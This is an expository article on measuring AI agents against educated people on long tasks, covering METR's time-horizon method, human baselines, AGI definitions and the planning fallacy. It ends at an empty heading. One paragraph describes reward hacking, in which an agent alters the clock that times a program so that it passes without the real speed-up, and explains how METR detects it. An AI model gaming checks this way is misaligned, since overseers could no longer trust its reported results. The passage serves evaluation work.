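# Language Models and Educated People on Long Cognitive Tasks

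## Long tasks, AI agents and what is being compared

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. Developers make one by adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve the program's predictions of how very large collections of human writing continue. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The best-known products of this kind, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, began as chatbots that answered typed questions. Companies now also use the same models for jobs that would take a person hours or days, such as repairing a large piece of software or preparing a research plan. Measuring how well the models do such jobs compared with educated people has become its own field.

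Much of that measurement concerns software, but a more ordinary job gives a better idea of what long work is like. Suppose someone has ten weeks to organise a two-day conference for 200 people on a fixed budget. No single part is very difficult. A graduate who had never run an event could probably manage the job, and a professional organiser would do it better and with less strain. The job is hard because it goes on for a long time and its parts depend on one another.

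### From language model to agent

A language model on its own can only produce text, so it cannot book a hall. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent similarly, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The harness, which some researchers prefer to call the "scaffold", is the software around the model that gives it the tools, manages its record of the work and controls when it stops.

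The organiser types an instruction to find three halls that hold 200 people on the chosen weekend and ask each for a price. The harness combines the instruction with a description of the tools (a web search, a mail account and a spreadsheet) in one text and sends it to the model. The model outputs a request, in a fixed format, to search the web for halls in the city. The harness recognises the format, runs the search, adds the results to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model. The model may then output a request to email the first hall. The harness sends the email and adds a confirmation to the text, and the loop repeats. It ends when the model outputs a message with no tool request, when a person interrupts, or when the work reaches a limit on time or text.

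The model's internal numbers do not change between passes. The agent's findings about halls are in the text or in files that the harness keeps, and the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a window of 1,000,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model for general use, which is room for several hundred thousand English words. The correspondence for one conference would probably fit, but it might not fit together with every web page, brochure and contract that the agent opened. The harness would then have to drop some of the text or replace it with a summary.

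Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, argue that the size of an agent's context window does not measure how long a job it can do. The window belongs to the model, the length of a task belongs to the task, and whether information survives from one day to the next depends on the whole system, so the three can vary independently. An agent with a very large window may start each morning with no record of yesterday's booking, while one with a small window may get through a ten-week task if its harness saves good notes.

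Chen and colleagues also report a recurring finding in the literature that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can finish, since the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. This is their reading of a large and very recent body of papers, which one annotator sorted mostly by rule, and they list how much ability comes from the model and how much from the harness as an open problem. In a comparison with people, any score therefore belongs to a model and a harness together. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do, allows for this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first tries a new model on a small practice set of tasks, chooses a harness that suits the model, and then runs the actual test. The people METR pays to attempt the same tasks generally get the same instructions and tools.

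### What makes a task long

METR does not count a large amount of work as a long task if it splits trivially into independent pieces. It describes a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could work on them side by side and finish within the hour. The same objection applies to searching ten million words of text for a few items. METR's example of a properly long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows which fixes came before.

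A long-horizon task is a connected piece of work that takes hours or more and in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Printing 200 name badges for a conference doesn't qualify, and neither does sending 200 confirmations, because the items don't depend on one another. Planning the conference does qualify, because its main decisions affect one another. The choice of hall determines the date, and the date determines which speakers can come. The speakers' travel and the food come out of the same budget, so if the food is too expensive, the organiser may have to reconsider the hall. Five people can share this work, and often do, but they have to keep talking to one another, which suggests that the parts are not independent.

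Chen and colleagues measure length differently, by the number of decisions or actions that a task requires in sequence, and they treat that number as a property of the task, whoever attempts it. In practice, though, a count of the steps actually taken depends partly on the worker. METR observes that agents take fewer actions than people on the tasks they complete, because they often write in one go what a programmer writes bit by bit, and they need to look up less. METR itself uses the working time of a skilled person, which has its own faults but can be timed directly.

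### Three lengths

A "thirty-hour task for an AI" could mean thirty hours of work for a person, thirty hours of running time for the agent, or thirty hours on the calendar. Suppose the conference takes its organiser 200 hours of work, spread over the ten weeks. An agent doing the same work might run for much less time, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It would still need the ten weeks, because it would have to wait just as long for printers, caterers and speakers to reply.

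People often confuse the first two of these lengths. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task at which METR expects a model to succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes skilled people. One of the researchers behind the measure, writing about its limits for METR (2026), first points out that it does not measure how long an AI can work alone.

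Figures from the winter of 2025–26, now outdated as a guide to what models can do, show how widely the lengths can differ. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an uncertainty range of under two hours to over twenty. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, worked in ordinary use before it stopped. The median was around 45 seconds, and in early January only about one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by late 2025 Anthropic was reporting that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours while building an entire workplace chat application.

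These numbers do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. The five hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take people. The 45 seconds are how long Claude runs in daily use, where it often stops to offer the user a choice or ask for missing information, and where users interrupt to correct it. The 30 hours are how long it ran in one demonstration, and they don't measure how long a programmer would have needed to build the same application. Anthropic concludes from its own comparison that users allow agents less independence than the agents could handle. That may well be right, but the evidence for it is loose. The company notes that a faster model would finish the same work in less time, and that METR's tests involve no other people and no real consequences.

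Calendar time raises a separate difficulty. A METR task is self-contained. The person or agent starts, works and hands in a result. Most jobs that take people months require collaboration, and as of January 2026 METR had no tasks with a back-and-forth between the agent and a human. For that reason, its researcher could not say whether a three-year time horizon would mean that an AI could replace an employee on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the job with no feedback at all. Much of the organiser's ten weeks is waiting. Each time a reply comes in, she has to resume a matter she left perhaps nine days earlier, and working faster helps little with that.

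### What ten weeks of organising demand

Like nearly all long work, the conference requires planning ahead, remembering, carrying out many steps, improving with experience, and judging quality.

Planning ahead means making decisions in week one based on guesses about week nine. Good halls get booked early, so the organiser reserves one before she knows how many people will register. The deposit then limits what she can offer speakers for travel. A choice that looked cheap at the start can leave too little money for lunch two months later.

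Remembering is harder than it sounds because there is seldom a cue when a fact becomes relevant. For example, a speaker mentions in week two that she uses a wheelchair, then in week seven the hall offers a nicer room on the second floor of a building with no lift. The hall's message contains no reminder of what the speaker said.

The work also includes hundreds of emails, payments and forms, and a wrong date in one invitation can end up on 200 train tickets. According to Chen and colleagues, agents typically fail over long runs by losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done, or drifting from the goal. They write that a junior engineer would not fail in these ways, but they offer this as a general observation, not as a test result.

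The tenth letter to a possible sponsor should be better than the first, because the writer has seen how the first nine were received. A person learns from this almost without trying, and will organise next year's conference faster. An AI agent can improve too, but while the model's weights stay fixed, the lessons have to be kept in the record of its work or in its notes.

Judging quality is a different problem, because some choices give no quick or clear signal of which option is right. A spreadsheet can confirm that the invoices total less than the budget, but nothing can confirm in week four that the opening panel will bore the audience. This affects how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague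 or slow to show. METR's latest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR had models design new tests of AI ability and that its staff found none of the designs useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, newer models were rated "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the gap is closing even here.

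In practice, these demands are hard to separate. If the wheelchair user ends up on the second floor, the cause could be poor memory, poor planning or a careless click on "accept". Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in real workplaces goals shift while people work, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job went well. He notes that we struggle to judge even human workers on projects lasting weeks or months. Trials are also expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a single 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and many programmers would have to give up their day jobs to make it. These difficulties help explain why direct trials of whole projects are scarce and a good part of the evidence concerns one demand at a time.

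### Two questions

Comparing models with educated people involves two questions. The first is where models match domain experts, meaning people with professional experience in the kind of work at hand. The second is where typical educated people, meaning adults with a university-level education and no special training in the task, still do better than models. These questions need separate answers, because an agent that organises a worse conference than a professional may still organise a better one than a graduate doing it for the first time.

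The strongest publicly available models in early December 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI and the Gemini 4 family from Google. Their ranking depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, but call it bad at software engineering.

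The evidence on the first question is already mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success depended greatly on the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring the training of new models and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tried models on its own office work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models of October scored 65% on average against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good piece of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra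 at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a newer round with six models, none of which reached the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

Those employees, like OpenAI's researchers, are specialists. A model falling short of them doesn't settle the second question, because these trials didn't test ordinary graduates on the same work.

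## Which people the models are compared with

A model's work on the ten-week conference could be compared with the work of any of five people or groups. A graduate who has never run an event is the typical educated person. A freelance organiser who starts this morning is a low-context worker, because she is skilled but doesn't know the client, the local halls or the sponsor who fell out with the committee last year. A professional organiser with years of experience is a domain expert, and the freelancer may be one too. The organiser who ran the last four editions has that experience and also knows this project. Finally, the committee could give the job to twenty professionals separately and keep only the best of the twenty conferences.

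A conference organized by an agent might be better than the graduate's, about as good as the freelancer's and worse than the others. "Human level" therefore means little unless the tester specifies which people the agent was compared with.

### Who takes the tests

METR compares models with low-context workers. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, while someone already familiar with the project would probably need less time. METR hires experienced programmers and other technical professionals, so these workers lack context but not skill. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relies on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". This objection limits how far METR's times apply to other people. Ordinary graduates would take longer over the same tasks, if they could do them at all, so the models would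 look better compared with them than METR's figures suggest.

Science tests tend to compare models with domain experts. *SciPredict* (2026) tests how well models predict the results of experiments in biology, chemistry and physics. Of the people who supplied its human score, 74.4% held doctorates, and the researchers matched the questions to each person's specialism.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a comparison with people who already know a project well. The project is a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR asked two of the most active contributors how much work their improvements had taken, and asked a model for the same estimate. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each one-percent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. METR then gave six models the same task. Only GPT-5.5 and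 Claude Opus 4.8, both since superseded, made gains cheaply enough to compete with the contributors, and the best result held only for budgets up to about $3,300. METR stresses that the human figure is very uncertain because it rests on recollection and estimates.

The hardest comparison is with the best of many experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They designed machine-learning experiments for eight tasks, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 beat this baseline, reaching the same results with less than half the computing time. However, there were only about three researchers per task, and adding more could only have raised the baseline.

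Studies rarely compare models with members of the public. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 424 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, but they were fact-checkers from a pool with experience of evaluating AI. They answered about 18 questions each in 53 minutes, or about three minutes a question. Researchers seem hardly ever to have given ordinary adults a task that takes even a full day, apart from some tests built on unfamiliar games.

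### The well-educated adult

One prominent proposal does use an educated non-specialist as the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for an AI whose abilities are as broad as a person's. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to have at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and to be at least as good at each.

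To measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which mental test scores rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests for individuals now follow it. The researchers adapted ten broad abilities from the theory, divided each into narrower skills with sample tasks, and made each ability worth ten points. A system that earned all 100 would count as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

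| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date and don't indicate how well Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would do. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed only these two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses figures from the 2025 table.

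The points also correspond rather loosely to what long tasks require. Planning is worth one point in a hundred, and the sample task is to plan a 14-day trip to three cities with fixed flight connections. Storing new memories is worth ten points, and its tasks include recalling what the user discussed with someone yesterday. Both models scored zero in this category.

The adult in the definition is more capable than a typical graduate. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a score of 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every ability tested, and many graduates would presumably lose points on calculus or musical judgement. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean it had 57% of an ordinary graduate's ability, and nobody knows what an ordinary graduate would score.

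Adding up points also lets a strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the simple average with a family of averages:

AGI_p = ( (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n )^(1/p)

The s values are the scores for the n abilities, each out of 100, and p controls how heavily a low score counts. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. At p = 0 it gives the geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root), and at p = −1 the harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull almost to zero. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score then falls from 58% (a point above the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4's falls from 27% to 7%.

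The formula causes part of that fall. If any score is zero, every average with p ≤ 0 is also zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Even then, a model with nine perfect scores and one zero would end up below 50%. That seems too harsh for an agent whose harness keeps good notes, since the notes can partly replace memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that such workarounds only hide the weakness and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

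*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for naming its reference group precisely, but finds it unclear whether answering when prompted is enough to meet it. This matters a lot for long work, because a model might answer every test question correctly and still fail to notice in week seven that the nicer room has no lift.

Tests designed for people may also be unsuitable for machines. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) points out that a good result in the bar exam is a reasonable sign that a student will make a competent lawyer, because the exam was made to assess people. It argues that an AI's score on a test measures performance on that test, not intelligence.

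In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue that earlier attempts, including the well-educated-adult definition, lack robust comparisons with human performance. They propose giving a large, demographically representative sample of adults the same tests as the AI, with the same instructions and tools, and reporting what percentage of the sample the AI beats on each of ten mental faculties. An AI above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each, while one at the 99th percentile would match almost everyone. This is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper are of invented systems. The sample would be open to anyone who had finished secondary school, so its median would probably be somewhat below the typical university graduate.

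### Students in front of unfamiliar software

*OSWorld* (2024), a well-known test of agents, does have a human score from non-experts. It consists of 369 tasks on a real computer, in programs for spreadsheets, email, image editing and so on. The testers were college computer science students with basic software skills who had never seen the tasks or the programs. They got 72.36% right, against 88% on a set of tasks that used only websites.

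By February 2026 a small model was close to that score. *Agent Alpha* (2026) reports 64.27% for an agent running on gpt-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and 54.29% for another agent running on the same model. The better agent explored several possible next moves before choosing one, and took almost 19 minutes per task instead of five. Far stronger models have come out since, and the best of them have very probably passed the students by now. But the students were computer science students using a program for the first time, and someone who has used the same spreadsheet every working day for years would be harder to beat. The tasks are also short, taking the agents only eight or nine steps on average.

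### How testers make a baseline

A human score depends on many small decisions about how to collect it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents handle biological work that matters for biosecurity, illustrates most of them. The researchers required participants to have a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. Participants also needed at least a year of relevant laboratory work and two years of programming, and the researchers checked their résumés. They paid $200 for each finished task and set a limit of five hours.

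How people are paid can affect the result. At $200 a task, a biologist who finishes in two hours earns $100 an hour, and one who needs all five hours earns $40 an hour. That rewards speed and gives people a reason to abandon a task that is going badly. METR pays by the hour and asks its testers to work as quickly as they can. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted the strongest possible baseline, so they also paid each researcher to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. This seems fair, because a model has already been trained on much of the published literature.

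Researchers must also decide whether people may use AI. ABC-Bench banned it, and the researchers enforced the ban by taking screenshots of participants' screens and comparing their answers with models' answers. Jaffe and Sherburn banned it for designing experiments and interpreting results, but an AI agent wrote all the code for both the people and the models. The fact-checkers on Prolific could use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them entirely, so their scores can't be treated as the performance of people working without AI. A ban gives a cleaner comparison, but an employer choosing between an agent and an employee would want to know what the employee can do with AI, and few office workers in 2026 work without it.

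The same test conditions can affect people and models differently. Burnell and colleagues want both to have the same instructions and external tools, and METR mostly provides this. But written instructions that include everything relevant suit a model very well. People doing their normal jobs rely on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, which a self-contained test doesn't measure.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities in AI models. Under the standard, developers should state how many people took part in the human test, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers must also report any differences between the human test and the AI test. If they tested no people, they should explain why a human comparison would have been inappropriate or impractical.

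### The people who give up

Some people never finish the hard tasks, and METR leaves them out when it estimates how long a task takes. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times only. Suppose five people attempt a task, of whom three finish in 4, 6 and 9 hours and two give up after 16. The geometric mean of the three successful times is the cube root of their product, 4 × 6 × 9 = 216, so the task counts as six hours long.

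If everyone is included, the median, or middle time, rises from 6 hours to 9. The two people who did not finish would have needed more than 16 hours, so the times in order are 4, 6, 9, more than 16 and more than 16. A model that completes the task is then credited with 9 hours of human work instead of 6. Timing only the finishers therefore makes a task look easier for people than it was and understates what the models achieved.

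ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that counting the failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Errors in METR's times could have a larger effect. If the times were all off by as much as one tester typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

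METR suspects an error in the opposite direction. Its testers lack the background that professionals have in their daily jobs, so it thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert needs. The two biases may partly cancel out, but nobody has shown that they do, so the hours attached to any task are best treated as approximate.

### What long baselines cost

Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks take 3,200 hours of skilled work, or eighty full working weeks. That costs $160,000 at METR's minimum of $50 an hour, and $480,000 at the $150 it assumed for the contest's contributors. Recruitment, checking and replacements for people who drop out add to the cost. Dropouts have to be replaced because a task with only two attempts would otherwise have one time to represent everybody. Collecting the times also takes months, during which new models may come out that can do the tasks easily.

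Testing ordinary graduates would cost even more. Their abilities vary more than those of selected professionals, so a representative sample would have to be larger. Twenty graduates per task would mean 32,000 hours of work, even at the experts' speed. Many would give up on a specialist task, and the tester would have paid for a week of work only to learn that the person couldn't do it. It is therefore understandable that researchers choose a few experts.

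### How educated people manage long work

Psychologists have studied how ordinary educated people handle long projects of their own. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing their final-year theses and asked when they would be done. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and 29.7% finished by the date they had given.

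The students also said when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Their answers averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished even by the date they gave. The true delay was longer than the averages suggest, because the 55.5-day average leaves out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later. METR's times are biased in the same way. Still, students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

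The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler and colleagues attribute it to people imagining how each step will go and dismissing past delays as one-off bad luck. In one of their experiments, the optimism disappeared when students had to connect their past experience with the new prediction. People predicting when somebody else would finish tended to choose too late a date.

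A typical graduate who spent several weeks organizing a conference would often run late or over budget, so an agent that overran by two weeks might be doing about as well as the person it replaced. Comparing the agent's result with the plan, instead of with a person's result, would hide this.

Professionals also underestimate how long tasks will take. *Backward planning*, a later paper on predicting completion times, cites evidence of underestimates in work-related tasks as well as personal and academic ones. Buehler and colleagues describe earlier research in which engineers at power stations consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls would take. Their best-known example is the Sydney Opera House, which was expected in 1957 to be finished early in 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million. Famous failures are a poor guide to ordinary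 projects, and promoters of public buildings sometimes give deliberately low estimates to win approval. The engineers had no such obvious motive, but their forecasts were group judgements, which can be more extreme than those of individuals.

A common remedy for the planning fallacy in project management is to forecast from similar finished projects as well as from the plan. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by the Project Management Institute, describes how a planner collects these projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project within that distribution. An organiser with records of four past conferences can start doing this, but a graduate organising a first conference would have to borrow someone else's records.

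## Measuring ability by how long a task takes a person

The hours that METR assigns to its tasks are approximate, but they are easier to interpret than most test scores because everyone has some idea of what a day's work is. A score of 65% against a rubric means little to a person who hasn't read the rubric. Models were doing better and better on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, but it remained unclear what the scores meant in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed describing a model by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in people's working time.

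### From a set of tasks to a curve

A program has to be able to score each of METR's tasks, so organizing a whole conference wouldn't qualify, but a small part of that job might. For example, an agent could be asked to write a program that assigns 200 guests to workshops, keeps every room within capacity and gives as many guests as possible their first choice. A script could check the result in a second. METR's actual tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than a working day.

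METR then pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It describes them as skilled professionals in those three fields, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most went to one of the world's top 100 universities, and those who attempt the software tasks have more experience than the others. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took to do the task while checking that it worked.

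The agent gets six runs at every task, because the same model doesn't always do the same thing. Each run starts from scratch and has a limit on time and on the amount of text. An agent that passes four of its six runs has a success rate of 67% on that task. The thousand or so runs could in theory finish in a day, but software breaks and tasks turn out to need repair, so a full test of one model takes at least one to two weeks.

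Agents sometimes pass without doing the task properly. For example, an agent that has to make a program faster might instead alter the clock that times it, and the scoring script would record a success. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it by using language models, searching for keywords and reading runs by hand. Several people then review the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary.

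What remains is a list of tasks, each with a human time and a success rate for the agent. Success generally falls as the human time rises, though with many exceptions, and METR draws a smooth curve through the points. It uses a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly 0% for very long ones:

success = 1 / (1 + e^(β(ln t − ln h))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

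Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, so the success rate is one half whatever the value of β. A computer finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's passes and failures.

The formula uses the logarithm of time, so doubling a task's length lowers the odds of success by the same factor whether the task grows from one hour to two or from eight hours to sixteen. That seems sensible, since an extra hour makes a large difference to a one-hour job but hardly any to a two-week job.

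### What the percentages mean for someone delegating work

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and β is 1, so that the formula becomes 1/(1 + t/16). These numbers are an illustration and belong to no particular model. They give the following lengths:

| Success rate | Length of task in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | about 1.8 hours |
| 99% | about 10 minutes |

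A manager who gives this agent two days' worth of programming can expect a correct result half the time. That is a good deal if an automatic test can tell the good results from the bad, because a failure then costs little more than the run. It is a poor one if somebody has to read the whole program to find out whether it works, which might take most of a day. With four-hour tasks the agent fails one time in five, so the manager still has to check everything, though most results will be correct. The manager could reasonably stop checking only for jobs of about ten minutes, and even then one in a hundred would be wrong, which is fine for a reminder email to a colleague but probably not for a payment to the hall.

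Repeated attempts at a task help less than they would if each attempt had an independent chance of success. If each attempt at a 16-hour task had an independent 50% chance, two attempts would produce at least one success 75% of the time. But in METR's data on GPT-5, an older model whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, results were often the same on every attempt. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks succeed half the time, a second attempt raises the overall success rate only from 50% to about 58%, and no number of attempts raises it above two thirds. A delegator therefore gains more by learning which kinds of task the agent can do than by running it repeatedly.

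The 50% horizon does not determine the horizon at other success rates. If the 50% horizon stays at 16 hours but the curve is flatter (β = 0.6), the 80% horizon drops from 4 hours to about 1.6. Partly for this reason, METR publishes both. It declines to publish a 99% horizon, which would require a great many very short tasks that are hard to design and time. A few faulty tasks would also spoil the result, since a perfect agent would score 99% if the scoring were wrong on one task in a hundred.

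### From one hour to twenty-seven

When Kwa and colleagues published their method in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year.

In January 2026 METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, taking the total from 170 to 228, and changed the description or the human completion time of 53 others. Many of the old tasks had been confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

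The same models had different horizons when METR measured them again with new tasks and different test software. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, progress looked faster. The doubling time shortened from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and it acknowledges that it added them without a rigid rule for what belongs in the set. GPT-4o and o3 also did significantly better on the old software than on the new.

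Within weeks, models had outgrown the revised task set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Three other recent models, including GPT-5.5, had no published horizon at that point.

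The November 2026 update introduced a new set of tasks, which Newsroom America reports includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reach up to 27 hours. They estimate that this figure doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year.

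That rate is uncertain because it depends on the choice of models and tasks. Growth from one hour to 27 in the twenty months since March 2025, for example, is one doubling every 4.2 months. Time Horizon 1.1 had already shown how much a change of tasks can affect the result. Still, the different calculations for the last two or three years all give a doubling time between about three months and five and a half. If tenfold annual growth continued, the best public model would reach 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027. To measure that, METR would need tasks of that length and people willing to attempt them.

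People's forecasts show how hard the trend is to judge while it is happening. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts guessing in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra, who had by then joined METR, considered her forecasts for software much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January guess, although it comes from harder tasks and the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

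### Against the people METR hired

People fail at long tasks too, so a horizon of 27 hours at 50% doesn't mean the model is half as good as a person. If two out of five professionals give up on a task, an agent that completes it half the time is not far behind the group, and it is ahead of the two who gave up.

The November update compares models and people more directly. Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted the same METR coding and optimisation tasks. In an optimisation task, the goal is to improve something measurable, such as a program's speed, as much as possible rather than to reach a pass mark, so a person's result can be compared with a model's. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR tested it on an optimisation task that METR (2026) describes as a limited-budget version of the public contest in training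 a small language model quickly.

These are domain experts who know little about the particular project, and the models have reached their level on this sort of work. "Usually" allows for people who still do better on particular tasks, and the best specialists in a field might do better on many. Typical educated people would do much worse than the models. A history graduate who has never programmed could not start most of the tasks, however many hours METR allowed. That result would be weak evidence of how the graduate and the models would compare at organising a conference, where the graduate knows roughly what to do and no program can score the outcome.

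### Objections to the measure

Kwa and colleagues listed several ways in which their tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin, otherwise a severe critic of the measure, gives them credit for it. Because a program scores the tasks, they tend to be less open-ended and to require fewer value judgements. The agent doesn't deal with anybody else, it seldom has to economise on a scarce resource, and its mistakes seldom have serious consequences. The conference organiser's job has all the features that these tasks tend to lack. She has to keep to a fixed budget and take account of a committee's opinions, and she can't return 200 train tickets bought for the wrong date.

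Witkin concludes that we learn "almost nothing" from the measure about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. METR accepts most of Witkin's premises. It calls its tasks much "cleaner" than paid work, and reports that agents did worse on the messier ones and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of letting a program score it. It also says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job. The November update moved towards messier work, and Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor calling the move towards more creative tests a welcome change.

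Witkin is right that nobody can read the future of office work from this chart, but "almost nothing" is too strong. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October 2026, so agents have improved on real work as well as on METR's clean tasks. The chart doesn't show the level of ability outside the fields it covers. METR repeated the exercise in other domains and found similar exponential growth from different starting points. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A difference of two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold, would separate a 27-hour horizon in programming from a 16-minute horizon in another field.

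#### Too few long tasks

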